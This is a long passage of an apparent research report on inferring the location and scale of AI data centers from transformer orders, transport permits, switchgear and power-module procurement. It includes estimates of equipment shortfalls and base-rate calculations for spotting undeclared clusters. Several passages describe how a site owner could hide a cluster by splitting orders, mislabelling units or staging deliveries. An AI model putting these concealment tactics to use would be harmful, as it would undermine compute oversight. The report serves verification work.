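None of these figures shows what share of transformers goes to aluminum smelters, chip factories or cryptocurrency mines, but single sites can be very large. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminum a year draws about 800 MW, roughly as much as OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

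Data centers accounted for just under 2 percent of American spending on electrical equipment in 2020. Wood Mackenzie thinks their share could reach 40 percent by 2030, but only if manufacturers expand quickly and developers find ways around the grid's delays. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) gives the 40 percent figure without those conditions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) compares $65 billion in data-center spending with a national total of $215 billion, a share of 30 percent. The spending includes switchgear, electrical panels and other equipment inside the site, so neither percentage gives data centers' share of large transformers.

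If every 100 MW of the expected 86 GW of growth used three 60 MVA transformers, developers would need roughly 2,600 of them over four years, or 650 a year. That is 14 percent of the about 4,600 transformers of 61 MVA or more that manufacturers sold worldwide in 2020. The true share could be lower, because the market has grown since then and some sites use existing transformers. It could also be higher, because this estimate leaves out data centers outside the United States.

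### The Johns Hopkins study of American shortages

A November 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University prompted headlines about how much data centers contribute to the shortage. The study, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), estimates how much equipment the United States will need each year until 2030 and how much of it manufacturers will have the materials to build. It covers grid transformers, the transformers and uninterruptible power supplies in data centers, and the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and car chargers.

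The calculation starts with new power stations and new loads. Each gigawatt of generation requires 5.67 GVA of transformers: 1.1 at the power station, 2.25 on the transmission grid and 2.32 on the distribution grid. Each gigawatt of data center load adds 1.25 GVA of transformers on the site. Yao and Dvorkin then add replacements for old equipment, using a standard formula for how machines wear out:

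F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

F(t) is the share of units that need replacing by age t, α sets the typical lifetime, and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. For transformers in normal conditions, α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6, so about 9 percent need replacing by age 30 and 65 percent by age 50.

The next step converts the GVA into tonnes of material. A GVA of ordinary transformers contains about 1,030 tonnes of steel and 66 tonnes of copper. Yao and Dvorkin estimate from industry and trade statistics how much of each material manufacturers can obtain, and a computer model divides these supplies among the types of equipment. The model first allocates materials for complete sets of equipment. When materials run short, it gives priority to grid transformers, then to power generation equipment, and last to data centers and car chargers.

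| Result for 2030 | Moderate growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment needed | 753.6 GVA | 946.6 GVA |
| Total shortfall | 120.3 GVA (16.0%) | 269.6 GVA (28.5%) |
| Shortfall of grid transformers | none | 107.3 GVA (14.5%) |

Copper runs short first, in 2027. Under high growth, the shortfall ranges from 202 to 347 GVA, depending on what share of the available materials goes to this equipment.

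Data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, and Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. The shortfall is much smaller than the total amount of equipment the United States will need. In the moderate scenario for 2030, data centers' own transformers and uninterruptible power supplies make up only about 4 percent of the equipment needed. That percentage understates data centers' total effect because it excludes the power-station and grid transformers that supply them.

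Neither article explains how the researchers arrived at two-thirds, but the figure fits the years before 2030 better than 2030. In the high-growth scenario, data centers and car chargers together account for 46.8 GVA of the 63.3 GVA shortfall in 2029 (74 percent), but 41.6 GVA of the 269.6 GVA shortfall in 2030 (15 percent).

Their share of the shortfall also depends on the model's priorities, which put data centers and car chargers last, so shortages affect them early. But Dvorkin told Tuddenham that in the real market, the first transformers will go to whoever pays the highest premium, and he doubts that a small utility can outbid a large data center company.

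The model also leaves out factory capacity, so it shows no shortage of grid transformers before 2030. But Wood Mackenzie put the American shortage of power transformers at 30 percent in 2025 (Solar Builder, *Less than meets the eye*) and 15 percent in 2026 (Wood Mackenzie, *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*). The study helps explain how materials could limit the grid, but it does not show what fraction of a manufacturer's orders come from data centers.

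### What an order contains

Some of the technical details in a transformer order rule out a data center almost immediately, but others are the same for nearly every buyer.

| Item in the order | Typical data center | Helps rule out | Does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages | 115–345 kV down to 11–35 kV | power stations, transmission substations | wind, solar and battery plants; chip factories; cryptocurrency mines; local utility substations |
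| Rating | 40–120 MVA per unit | large power stations, transmission substations | most other buyers |
| Identical units | two or more, including a spare | single replacements, many wind and solar plants | chip factories, utilities that buy in bulk |
| Cooling | oil, radiators and fans | almost nobody | almost everybody |
| Impedance | ordinary value, the same for every unit | replacements that must match an older unit | most new substations |
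| Load profile | high day and night | local utility substations; wind, solar and battery plants | smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| Delivery place and date | new substation beside new buildings, shortly before they open | power stations, existing substations | any buyer who gives a warehouse address |

Generator step-up transformers are the easiest to exclude. Their low-voltage winding has to match the generator's voltage, commonly 13 to 27 kV for a large generator, and carry its full current, which is about 11,500 amperes for a 400 MVA generator at 20 kV. Each generator usually has its own transformer, and the order normally specifies different winding connections from those of a transformer that lowers the voltage. But a data center with its own power plant may also buy step-up transformers, so an observer who excluded them all could miss it.

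Wind, solar and battery plants are harder to exclude. In the United States, cables within these plants commonly operate at 34.5 kV, and one or more main transformers raise that to 138 or 230 kV. A data center can step power down between the same two voltages, and a small wind farm needs about the same MVA. But the winding connections often differ. Many plants also have no spare transformer, because a failure costs the owner income but doesn't cut off customers. Location also helps, since a solar farm covers far more land than a data center of the same power.

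A replacement order is usually for a single unit at an existing substation. The unit may have to fit an old foundation and match the impedance of the transformer beside it, so the two share the load properly. These details can link the order to a particular place on the grid.

A utility's new local substation can look exactly like a data center's. Both may need several 50 or 60 MVA transformers that lower 138 kV to 13.8 kV and have tap changers that work under load. Their loads differ because homes and offices use much less power at night, but the manufacturer may never see a load profile. It can design the transformer to run at full rating all the time, however the customer plans to use it.

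Smelters need special transformers for the equipment that converts their supply to direct current. These units deliver tens of thousands of amperes at no more than a couple of thousand volts, so they are easy to tell from a data center's main transformers. But a smelter may also need ordinary transformers between the grid and this equipment, and those are much harder to tell from a data center's.

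Orders for chip factories most closely resemble those for data centers. A chip factory runs day and night and loses valuable products if the power fails, so its owner also wants a spare transformer. A 100 MW factory could order the same three 60 MVA units as a 100 MW data center, with identical voltages, cooling and impedance. Only the buyer and the delivery address would distinguish the two orders. However, companies build few chip factories and usually announce them years in advance, which makes their orders easier to identify.

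Cryptocurrency mines use the same voltages as AI data centers and draw similarly steady power. Miners can tolerate interruptions, so they often have no spare transformer. But the lack of a spare doesn't reliably rule out an AI site, because a mine can later become one. Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner, has converted mining sites to house AI chips for the cloud company CoreWeave.

The manufacturer can also be a clue, because an American order for a large Chinese transformer is more likely than average to be for a data center. According to Wood Mackenzie, American utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformers, while data centers have bought Chinese units of 100 MVA or more to shorten their wait. This clue may not last under the new American import restrictions, though Wood Mackenzie says it is unclear how they will apply to data centers.

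### What happens when the search is for one or two sites

Suppose an observer combines these clues into a test and applies it to 1,000 orders. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Data centers account for 15 percent of the orders, and the test flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest:

- 150 data-center orders × 80% = 120 correct flags
- 850 other orders × 10% = 85 false alarms

The test flags 205 orders, of which 120, or 59 percent, are for data centers. It misses the other 30. The general formula is:

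share of flags that are correct = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here, p is the share of orders that are for data centers, d is the share of data-center orders that the test flags, and f is the share of other orders that it flags by mistake. The result is sensitive to f. If many local utility substations look like data centers and f rises to 30 percent, the test produces 255 false alarms, and only 32 percent of its flags are correct.

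If 59 percent of the orders a test flags are for data centers, the test would be useful for estimating how many data centers a country is building. Finding an undeclared cluster, one whose owner has broken an agreement by not reporting it, is much harder. Suppose two of the 150 data-center orders are for undeclared clusters. On average, the test would flag 1.6 of them, along with about 118 orders for declared data centers and the 85 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged orders would be for an undeclared cluster.

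The observer can narrow down the orders by removing those that match known projects. The table compares two lists of known projects. The first covers 15 percent of declared data centers and no other buyers. The second covers 95 percent of declared data centers and 90 percent of other buyers, including power stations, factories and utility substations.

| Orders remaining, on average | Declared data centers | Undeclared clusters | Other buyers | Total | Share undeclared |
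|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 148 | 2 | 850 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| After the test | 118 | 1.6 | 85 | 205 | 0.8% |
| After the test and the first list | 101 | 1.6 | 85 | 187 | 0.9% |
| After the test and the second list | 6 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 16 | 10% |

Inspectors could check 16 sites with satellite images or visits, but checking 187 would take far more work. The list of other buyers matters as much as the list of data centers, because even an observer who recognized every declared data center would still have 85 false alarms until someone matched them to solar farms, factories and substations.

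Public lists of data centers are currently closer to the first example. The facilities in Epoch AI's catalog of large sites house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Their share of transformer orders could be different. A government could build a much more complete list of the data centers in its own country from the connection requests its utilities receive.

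A list of known projects can also include too many. The American Public Power Association reports that Wood Mackenzie counts about 600 GW of American data center projects still looking for power, and 183 GW with construction or supply agreements with utilities. If an observer accepted all of them as known projects, almost any order could match one by chance. It is better to count only projects with agreements and to check that the number of transformers fits the site. For example, if a site declared as 100 MW received six 60 MVA transformers, the order would need an explanation, since three are enough. The reason could still be innocent, such as the temporary units at Abilene.

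The calculation assumes that the owner of an undeclared cluster doesn't disguise the order. If so, and if the test's errors are independent, the test misses both clusters only 4 percent of the time. But an owner could order the transformers one at a time, describe them as replacements, or claim that they are for a declared factory. If such tricks cut the detection rate from 80 to 30 percent, the test would miss both 49 percent of the time. A false claim about a factory could also lead the observer to remove a correctly flagged order from the list.

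### AI and other computing

Even a correctly identified data center may not be used for AI. The same three 60 MVA transformers could supply 50,000 H100s or ordinary servers that store video and process bank payments.

Before the AI boom, few data center campuses drew more than a few hundred megawatts, so an order for a 1,000 MW campus very probably involves AI. An order for a 100 MW campus is weaker evidence of AI, because many ordinary cloud data centers are that large.

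The way AI training uses power could be another clue. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power draw can rise and fall within seconds. Meta observed swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 model. A buyer might mention such swings so the manufacturer can design for them, but a buyer that smooths them with batteries or software has no reason to. Clusters that answer users' questions instead of training models have less pronounced swings.

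The buyer may not know what the transformers will power either, as with the first substation at Abilene. Even after a site opens, a tenant can replace ordinary servers with AI chips without changing the main transformers, as long as total power stays within their rating.

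## Moving transformers by road, rail and water

A buyer can keep a site's address from the transformer maker until late in production, but nobody can plan the delivery without it. A unit of 100 tonnes or more needs special vehicles and permission from the authorities whose roads it uses. Those authorities keep their own records, which an observer could search without the maker's cooperation.

### From the factory to the foundation

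After the final test, workers drain the oil, take off the bushings and radiators, and fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen to keep moisture out of the insulation. The oil and loose parts travel on ordinary trucks. Shock recorders on the tank let engineers check afterwards whether a jolt could have shifted the core.

Most large units for American sites come from abroad, so they often travel first by ship. Crane Briefing's *Edwards hauls transformer from Belgium to backroads of Ohio* (2023) describes the delivery of a 255-tonne transformer that replaced a failed one at a power station in southern Ohio. The ocean and river legs were fairly simple, but the road from the barge landing to the station was hard. Rivers can also shorten the road leg in Britain. National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, brought a 174-tonne unit by boat from Rotterdam and up the River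 Parrett to Bridgwater, close to the substation.

Transformers rarely travel by air, but Breakbulk News' *Hitachi Energy airlifts transformers to US amid AI data center demand* reports that Hitachi Energy flew two units of more than 80 tonnes each from Warsaw to Chicago on an Antonov An-124, one of the world's largest cargo aircraft. The units were for a data center that needed them sooner than a ship could deliver them.

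On land, railroads carry the largest units on Schnabel cars. A Schnabel car separates into two halves, and the transformer hangs between them as the middle of the car. According to *What is a Schnabel car?*, these cars have up to 22 axles, carry 392 to 523 tons and can be 175 feet (53 meters) long when loaded. Only ten of them served the American electrical industry in April 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Electricity Grid* (2023). Watching these cars would miss most data-center units, which are light enough for heavy-duty flatcars, although ten cars would be much easier to watch than the 30 or more companies that can build a 500 MVA transformer.

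American railroads must approve any load that weighs more than 220,000 pounds (100 tonnes), is wider than 10 feet 6 inches, or reaches more than 15 feet 10 inches above the rail, according to a presentation by HLI (2016). The request for approval lists the shipper, receiver, cargo, weight, dimensions, origin, destination and proposed date. These requests would be an excellent record for an observer tracking transformers, but the railroads are mostly private companies, and public-records laws generally do not cover their files. A government would have to compel them to share the requests.

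Rail track reaches few substations, so a trailer usually covers the last few miles. Truckinginfo's *WD 40 among tools used by Edwards crew to move massive transformer* describes how a crew transfers a transformer from rail to road by jacking it up, building a short set of rails under it, and sliding it across to the trailer. When a Swedish transformer exceeded the national rail limit, the transport company Mammoet carried it in a frame inches above the road, according to IPESearch's *Mammoet inland transformer transportation*. The frame spreads the weight over a longer stretch of road and helps the load pass under bridges and power lines.

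At the substation, another crew slides the transformer onto its foundation, refits the parts, fills the tank with oil under vacuum, and tests it. According to ABB Review (2010), replacing a failed transformer usually takes several weeks or months, including transport.

### Weights and the permits they require

Two recent deliveries give both a rating and a weight. A 225 MVA unit for a Texas data center weighed 168 tonnes and was 9.2 meters long, 3.7 wide and 5.0 high, according to Transformer Technology's *PTT Delivers Transformer for Texas Data Center Project* (2026). A 160 MVA unit for a London substation weighed 110 tonnes, according to Transformer Technology's *110-Ton Siemens Energy Transformer Completes Complex Journey to London Docklands* (2026). Assuming that both are shipping weights, the scaling rule for transformers gives estimates for other sizes:

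weight = known weight × (rating ÷ known rating)^0.75

For a 60 MVA unit, scaling from the Texas example gives 168 × (60 ÷ 225)^0.75 = 62 tonnes, and scaling from the London example gives 53 tonnes. In an Ohio move reported by WHIO, a local broadcaster, the transformer weighed just over 350,000 pounds and the loaded vehicle just over 500,000, so the table adds 43 percent for trailers and tractors. The table's dimensions come from the Texas unit.

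| Rating | Weight without oil | Length × width × height | Weight with vehicles | Permit in Texas | Procedure in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MVA | 53–62 t | 6.6 × 2.6 × 3.6 m | 75–90 t | routine | notice only |
| 100 MVA | 77–91 t | 7.5 × 3.0 × 4.1 m | 110–130 t | routine or superheavy | notice only |
| 300 MVA | 175–210 t | 9.9 × 3.9 × 5.4 m | 250–300 t | superheavy | special order |
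| 500 MVA | 260–305 t | 11.2 × 4.5 × 6.1 m | 370–440 t | superheavy | special order |

Real transformers vary in size, and designers keep the largest ones low enough for the transport route. The Belgian transformer was 11 meters long but less than 5.5 meters wide and high.

The table suggests that permit records, like the order books for large transformers, would not reveal a site that uses several 60 MVA units instead of a few big ones. Units of that size travel under permits that also cover construction machines and other common heavy loads.

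### How a permit works in Texas

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits, and the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) checks the bridges. According to TxDOT's *Superheavy Loads*, a load counts as superheavy if its weight, including vehicles, is above 254,300 pounds (115 tonnes), or above 200,000 pounds on a short vehicle. Lighter overweight loads can travel in normal traffic, with an escort if they are too long or too wide.

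TxDMV's *Superheavy Single-Trip Permits* and the Texas Administrative Code's *Single-Trip Permits Issued Under Transportation Code, Chapter 623, Subchapter D* set out the procedure for superheavy loads:

1. The hauler applies online six to eight weeks before the move, unless the state already has an approved route on file. It gives its federal carrier number and submits a signed certificate and a loading diagram.
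2. TxDMV works out a tentative route from the size of the load, ignoring the weight at this stage.
3. The hauler inspects the route and confirms in writing that the load will fit.
4. A state-certified engineering firm working for the hauler calculates whether the bridges and culverts can bear the load, and sends TxDOT a report.
5. If TxDOT approves the route, TxDMV issues the permit.

The fees normally come to $935: $60 for the permit, $375 for highway maintenance and $500 for supervision. The move itself costs far more. One utility told GAO that it paid over $400,000 to truck a large transformer about 275 miles. The supervision fee falls to $35 for an identical load on the same route within 30 days, so an observer who saw a run of discounted permits could tell that several matching units had gone to one place.

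The permit covers one trip, at stated times, between a specific origin and destination. TxDMV issues it in the hauler's name, so the record may not reveal who owns the transformer, but it shows where the transformer went. Anyone can request such records under the Texas Public Information Act, although the state can withhold some information about critical infrastructure and some confidential business information.

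### How Britain handles the same loads

National Highways, the government company that runs England's main roads, classes any vehicle above 44 tonnes as an abnormal load. British hauliers notify the authorities of these loads through an online system called ESDAL. Police and bridge owners can use it to see maps of the proposed routes, according to National Highways' *Advice for authorities*.

The notice a hauler must give depends on the total weight. For loads of up to 80 tonnes, Cumbria Police list two working days' notice to road and bridge authorities. Between 80 and 150 tonnes, the hauler must give those authorities five days' notice and the police two. The hauler must also promise to pay for any damage to roads and bridges.

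The hauler needs a special order from National Highways for a move above 150 tonnes, or for a load more than 6.1 meters wide or 30 meters long. It should apply at least ten weeks ahead, and National Highways' *Aide memoire notification requirements for moving abnormal loads* warns that approval is discretionary. The driver must carry the order during the trip.

A British official could therefore search one national system for heavy loads, while an American official would need records from every state on the route and often from counties too. The public has no such easy access in either country. A British researcher could file a freedom-of-information request with National Highways or a police force, but either can refuse on security or commercial grounds.

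### What real moves gave away

Road authorities often publish the details of transformer moves to warn drivers. In November 2026 the Ohio Department of Transportation announced the date and full route of a 523,000-pound transformer load two days before it left a dock on the Ohio River. J News Network's *Super load* (2026) gives the destination as a site on U.S. 68 near the line between Clinton and Brown counties. The route was 127 miles long, although its ends are only about 40 miles apart in a straight line.

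The notice did not name the owner, but an observer could use the scaling rule to estimate the transformer's rating at about 220 to 280 MVA if the published weight included the trailer, or 360 to 450 MVA if it did not. Either rating would be enough for a substation of interest, and satellite images of a short stretch of U.S. 68 could show what stood next to it.

Other notices identify the user. WHIO reported that the 350,000-pound unit was going to a Honda battery plant. When National Grid announced a transformer for its Willesden substation in west London, it said the work would prepare the network for a new data center. That is especially useful to an observer because National Grid, rather than the data center's developer, would have ordered the transformer. A maker's advertising can also reveal a location. Virginia Transformer's *August 2026* (2026) mentions a 200.4 MVA unit for a data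 center in Plano, Illinois, a town small enough to search quickly.

The public account of the Texas delivery leaves out the site but includes details that help estimate its power capacity and narrow down its location. The 225 MVA unit was the fourth identical one that Pennsylvania Transformer Technology had made for the data center. If the site has only these four and one is a spare, the other three can supply about 640 MW. The fourth unit traveled 1,375 miles by rail and 11 by truck, so the site is within 11 miles of a place where a crew can unload a heavy rail car. At 370,545 pounds, the unit was well above the superheavy limit even without a trailer. If any of those 11 miles were on state highways, TxDMV should have a permit that gives the destination.

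Utilities and officials sometimes withhold a transformer's route. The Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility, named the power station that would receive a transformer but withheld the exact route "for security reasons", according to its *January 2026 Update* (2026). Maryland officials announced on a Saturday that a 560,500-pound transformer would cross Harford County on Monday night, but they gave no route, as reported by Clark (2026) in *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday*.

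The best-documented transport to an AI site involves mainly equipment other than transformers. The hauler Edwards Moving and Rigging planned more than 50 trips from a river dock to Homer City, Pennsylvania, where a power plant and data center are under construction. WPXI's *Engineer explains how months-long data center delivery could impact traffic* (2026) gives the roads and the cargo weights, which range from 238,000 to 440,000 pounds, but not the number of loads that are transformers. The first two gas turbines were in place by November 19, according to WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026). The developer had never hidden the project, so the deliveries mostly helped outsiders follow its progress.

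### How useful transport records are

The main weakness of transport records is that they come late. A buyer may order a transformer more than two years before delivery, but the permit application comes only weeks before. Haulers start planning before the application. Edwards worked with Pennsylvania's transportation department and bridge engineers for seven or eight months before the first Homer City load, so officials there knew about the deliveries long before the public warnings.

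The time between a transformer's delivery and its startup varies. Oklahoma Gas & Electric moved half-million-pound transformers to its Horseshoe Lake power plant in 2025, more than a year before the new generators were due to start, according to OK Energy Today's *First of new monster transformers arrives at OGE plant in Harrah* (2025). A developer rushing to open a data center would probably leave only a few months.

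Transport records can also reveal equipment that order books miss. One of the transformers at Abilene came from a nearby substation, so it needed no new order but still had to be hauled. The same is true of temporary units and of spares that a utility moves between sites. In August 2025, for example, National Grid planned to move a transformer 142 miles from one existing substation to another.

However, one record may cover only part of a journey. A transformer can sit in a storage yard for months, and a buyer who wanted to hide its destination could send it there first. The observer would then also need the permit for the second trip. Many superheavy loads are also not transformers. Pennsylvania's notices, for example, include wind turbine motor housings, as in PennDOT's *Highland North Wind Farm Project* (2026).

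Ship tracking can add the first leg of an imported transformer's journey. Large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, and anyone can follow them online, but the broadcasts do not list the cargo. American import manifests normally give the shipper, the receiver and the weight. Commercial services sell this data, though importers can ask customs to keep their names confidential. Combining a ship's arrival at a river port with a manifest and a road permit could connect a foreign factory to an American substation.

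Satellites are better for checking a destination than for following a trailer. The Nebraska trailer was 310 feet (94 meters) long, large enough to see easily in commercial images, but its operator planned to move it overnight, when ordinary cameras would not have captured it. Hauliers also moved the London transformer overnight. But once a permit gives an address, an analyst can order images of the site and look for server halls.

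In China, hauliers also need permits for oversized loads and must declare the cargo, weight and route. The Chinese government could therefore trace a transformer much as Texas could, but foreign researchers do not appear to have access to a national set of these permits. Chinese companies and state media publicize some moves of very large transformers for ultra-high-voltage lines, but this would not help researchers find a data center that the government wants to hide. Ship tracking and foreign customs records would not help either, because a Chinese factory can deliver to a Chinese site without using a seaport. The 50 and 63 MVA units that Chinese utilities commonly buy are also light enough to attract little attention on the road.

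## Medium-voltage switchgear and small transformers inside the site

A 100 MW data center may have only three main transformers, but its internal network needs dozens of smaller ones, along with switchgear and backup power. Too many companies make this equipment for it to be a chokepoint. But the orders for each site are unusually large, and some of the equipment has few uses outside data centers, so these orders can still reveal something about AI data centers.

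### How many units a 100 MW site needs

The site needs 105 MVA by the sizing rule. That takes 42 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA, a common size, before spares. It would take 35 units of 3 MVA or 27 of 4 MVA. Meta's design gives a similar number, since its 60 switchboards for 150 MW correspond to 40 for 100 MW.

The table's estimates for the rest of the equipment assume one generator, one switchboard and two uninterruptible power supplies for each transformer, as in the Microsoft building that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reconstructed.

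| Equipment | What it does | Units at a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Main transformers, 60 MVA | lower the line voltage to 11–33 kV | 3, including a spare |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | splits the power among the halls and isolates faults | depends on the cable layout, probably dozens of cabinets |
| Distribution transformers, 2.5 MVA | lower 11–33 kV to 415 volts | 42 |
| Diesel generators | supply power during an outage | 42 |
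| Low-voltage switchboards | divide each transformer's output among circuits | 42 |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | provide power until the generators start | 84, including duplicates |

The number of spare transformers depends on the design. Large cloud companies often install four power chains, from the transformer to the rack, for a load that three can carry. At that ratio, the site would have 56 distribution transformers. Duplicating every transformer would bring the total to 84, but builders usually duplicate only the equipment closer to the racks.

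### Who makes the equipment

Schneider Electric of France and Eaton, legally based in Ireland, make nearly everything between the main transformers and the racks. ABB makes switchgear and uninterruptible power supplies. Siemens, a separate company from Siemens Energy, makes medium- and low-voltage switchgear. The American company Vertiv specializes in backup power, power distribution and cooling. Hitachi Energy and Toshiba also make distribution transformers, as do many regional companies, such as Prolec GE in Mexico, WEG in Brazil and Astor in Turkey.

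In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Energy identified 34 manufacturers in the American market for distribution transformers, and *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) still uses that count. The category covers units rated up to 5 MVA, with an input of at most 34.5 kV and an output of at most 600 volts. It includes both the 2.5 MVA units in a data center and the much smaller ones on utility poles, so some of the 34 manufacturers may not make the sizes that data centers buy.

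Only about 30 to 45 independent companies worldwide can build a 500 MVA transformer. Probably hundreds can build a 2.5 MVA one, since the 260 companies that make power transformers presumably could, and so could many companies that make nothing larger.

Market shares are hard to establish because estimates of the market's size conflict. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $12.4 billion for North America in 2024, while MarketsandMarkets, a market-research company, puts the world market at $18.5 billion. Together, these figures would give North America two-thirds of the world market, which is implausible given the size of China's grid.

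### Why entry is easier

A maker of distribution transformers can build the same design many times. Many other industries buy the same sizes, so a new company can sell to them before it wins a data center contract.

A factory for small transformers can also be much simpler. By the scaling rule for weight, a 2.5 MVA transformer weighs five or six tonnes without oil, which an ordinary workshop crane can lift. An American 34.5 kV winding typically has to withstand a lightning pulse of 150 or 200 kV, compared with about 650 kV for a 138 kV winding. The heating test for a 2.5 MVA unit with 6 percent impedance needs a 0.15 MVA supply, compared with about 7 MVA for a 60 MVA unit.

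Distributors and buyers' cooperatives can keep standard units in stock. United Utility Supply, a cooperative based in Kentucky, holds about 10,000 transformers and shipped several hundred in the first few days after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Most of its transformers are probably much smaller than 2.5 MVA, but nobody could keep a comparable stock of main transformers, because they are custom-built.

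Waits for distribution transformers have also fallen faster. Buyers waited about two years in 2024, and an industry report that year predicted that new factories would take three to five years to relieve the shortage. By the second quarter of 2025 the wait had fallen to 30 weeks, according to a consultancy's estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. American buyers of power transformers were then waiting 128 weeks on average. Lower demand may partly explain the drop in waits for distribution transformers. Because the wait is shorter, an order for these transformers gives an observer much less warning of a new site.

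### What an order can reveal

An observer tracking every seller would also have to track distributors. American utilities mostly buy distribution transformers directly from the manufacturer, but commercial and industrial customers generally buy through distributors, so the manufacturer may not know who the final buyer is.

The size of the order is a better clue. A hospital or factory may need a handful of 2.5 MVA transformers, whereas a 100 MW data center needs at least 42 identical ones. Output voltage also helps in the United States, where ordinary buildings use 480 or 208 volts, so a large order for 415-volt units very probably comes from a data center. Voltage is a weaker clue for data centers that use 480 volts, and it is useless in Europe and China, where ordinary buildings run on about 400 volts.

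Orders for uninterruptible power supplies may be even more informative. A solar farm, a smelter or a utility substation may buy main transformers much like a data center's, but none of them needs 100 MW of battery-backed power.

However, a buyer who wanted to hide the site could split the order. If six manufacturers each supplied seven transformers, each order would look like one for a factory. An observer would have to combine the records of all six to notice the site, and some of the units might have been sold through distributors.

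### Supply contracts with data center companies

Data center companies have begun to reserve the output of these factories years in advance. In November 2025, Schneider Electric (2025) announced a $1.9 billion agreement to supply Switch, an American data center company, with power modules and chillers. On the same day, it announced a $373 million agreement with Digital Realty for uninterruptible power supplies and low-voltage switchgear. Data Center Frontier's *Schneider Electric's $2.3 Billion in AI Power and Cooling Deals Sends Message* (2025) compares these agreements to chip buyers reserving production capacity.

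The Digital Realty agreement includes a dedicated production line for switchgear but leaves the company free to buy from others, according to TechInformed. An inspector at that line would know that everything it made was for data centers, whereas an order for main transformers rarely shows so clearly what the equipment is for.

A contract's value also gives a rough idea of the capacity it covers. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that Vertiv has typically supplied about $3.5 million of equipment per megawatt, and can supply about $7 million per megawatt with complete prefabricated systems. If Schneider Electric's prices are similar, the Switch contract covers 270 to 540 MW. The main transformers for that much capacity would cost only about $16 million to $32 million.

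But neither the buyer's name nor the value shows where the equipment will go. Switch has campuses in several states, and Digital Realty operates hundreds of data centers. Both rent space to other companies, so Schneider Electric may never learn whose chips the equipment will power.

### Prefabricated power modules

Builders increasingly buy this equipment as power modules, which are factory-built rooms or open frames that hold switchgear, backup power and often a transformer, already wired and tested. A shortage of electricians is one of the main reasons. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving the electrical work into a factory gets a server hall ready in about 13 months instead of nearly 17. They track more than 1,000 sites that use some form of prefabrication, with over 61 GW of capacity.

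Modules could reduce the number of companies an observer has to question about a site, because one company may assemble all the equipment. Which company knows most depends on who buys the parts:

- Amazon designs its own modules, buys the equipment and uses an outside partner. In such arrangements the transformer maker knows the operator's name, but may ship to an assembly plant instead of the data center.
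- Contractors such as Comfort Systems buy the parts for the customer and deliver finished modules. The contractor knows the site, while the transformer maker may know only the contractor.
- Vertiv sells a complete system in blocks of 12.5 MW, so eight blocks would make up 100 MW. Vertiv therefore knows the customer, the site and its capacity.

The largest makers favor big projects and sometimes require a minimum order, which pushes smaller developers toward contractors. Someone tracking only Schneider Electric, Siemens and Vertiv would therefore see more of the giant campuses than the smaller sites. The whole market for modules, including cooling and complete data centers, has more than 80 suppliers, according to Bontigui and colleagues.

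Modules also change what transport records can show. An ordinary truck can carry a single 2.5 MVA transformer. A 500 kW power module from Schneider Electric weighs 50,000 pounds (23 tonnes), which is about the heaviest load a standard American truck can carry without a permit. Larger modules need permits, and a big site receives many of these larger modules. But the developer Compass has a Schneider Electric module factory next to its campus in Red Oak, Texas, so those modules hardly need to use public roads.

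### The shift to 800-volt direct current

Chips run on direct current, and today's data centers usually convert the supply inside or close to the rack. That becomes impractical as racks draw more power. A 600 kW rack needs about 11,100 amperes at 54 volts, but only 750 at 800 volts. In the same conductor, the lower current would produce less than half a percent as much heat. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft have therefore developed a common specification for distributing direct current at 800 volts.

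StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* describes three layouts, each of which moves the conversion further from the chips:

| Layout | Planned date | Where the conversion takes place | Effect on other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | third quarter of 2026 | in a cabinet beside the server racks | the building's electrical system stays the same |
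| Power center | third quarter of 2027 | in one unit for several racks | removes the cabinets beside the racks |
| Power block | 2029 for the version with solid-state transformers | in a large unit for the hall | removes low-voltage switchgear and, eventually, ordinary distribution transformers |

The central uninterruptible power supplies may also disappear, because power racks can contain their own batteries. But Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026), in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, expect landlords to keep the central supplies for longer, since their tenants use a mix of equipment. Another option is to put the backup at medium voltage, as ABB has done at Applied Digital's 400 MW AI campus in North Dakota.

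The first data centers to use 800-volt direct current are already running. They include Foxconn's 40 MW site in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, according to NAND Research. In November 2026 the Chinese company Envision said it had completed the first commercial deployment of an integrated 800-volt system, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system* reports that the campus could eventually reach 3 GW and house a million AI chips. Western suppliers' records would probably show little of such a system.

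800-volt equipment is useful to an observer mainly because it points specifically to AI. It supplies dense racks of AI chips, while storage, network switches and cooling can stay on alternating current. A 100 MW site with about 75 MW for computing would need roughly a hundred power racks of 660 to 800 kW each. An observer could tell from an order of that size that the site houses AI chips, but could not tell this from an order for main transformers.

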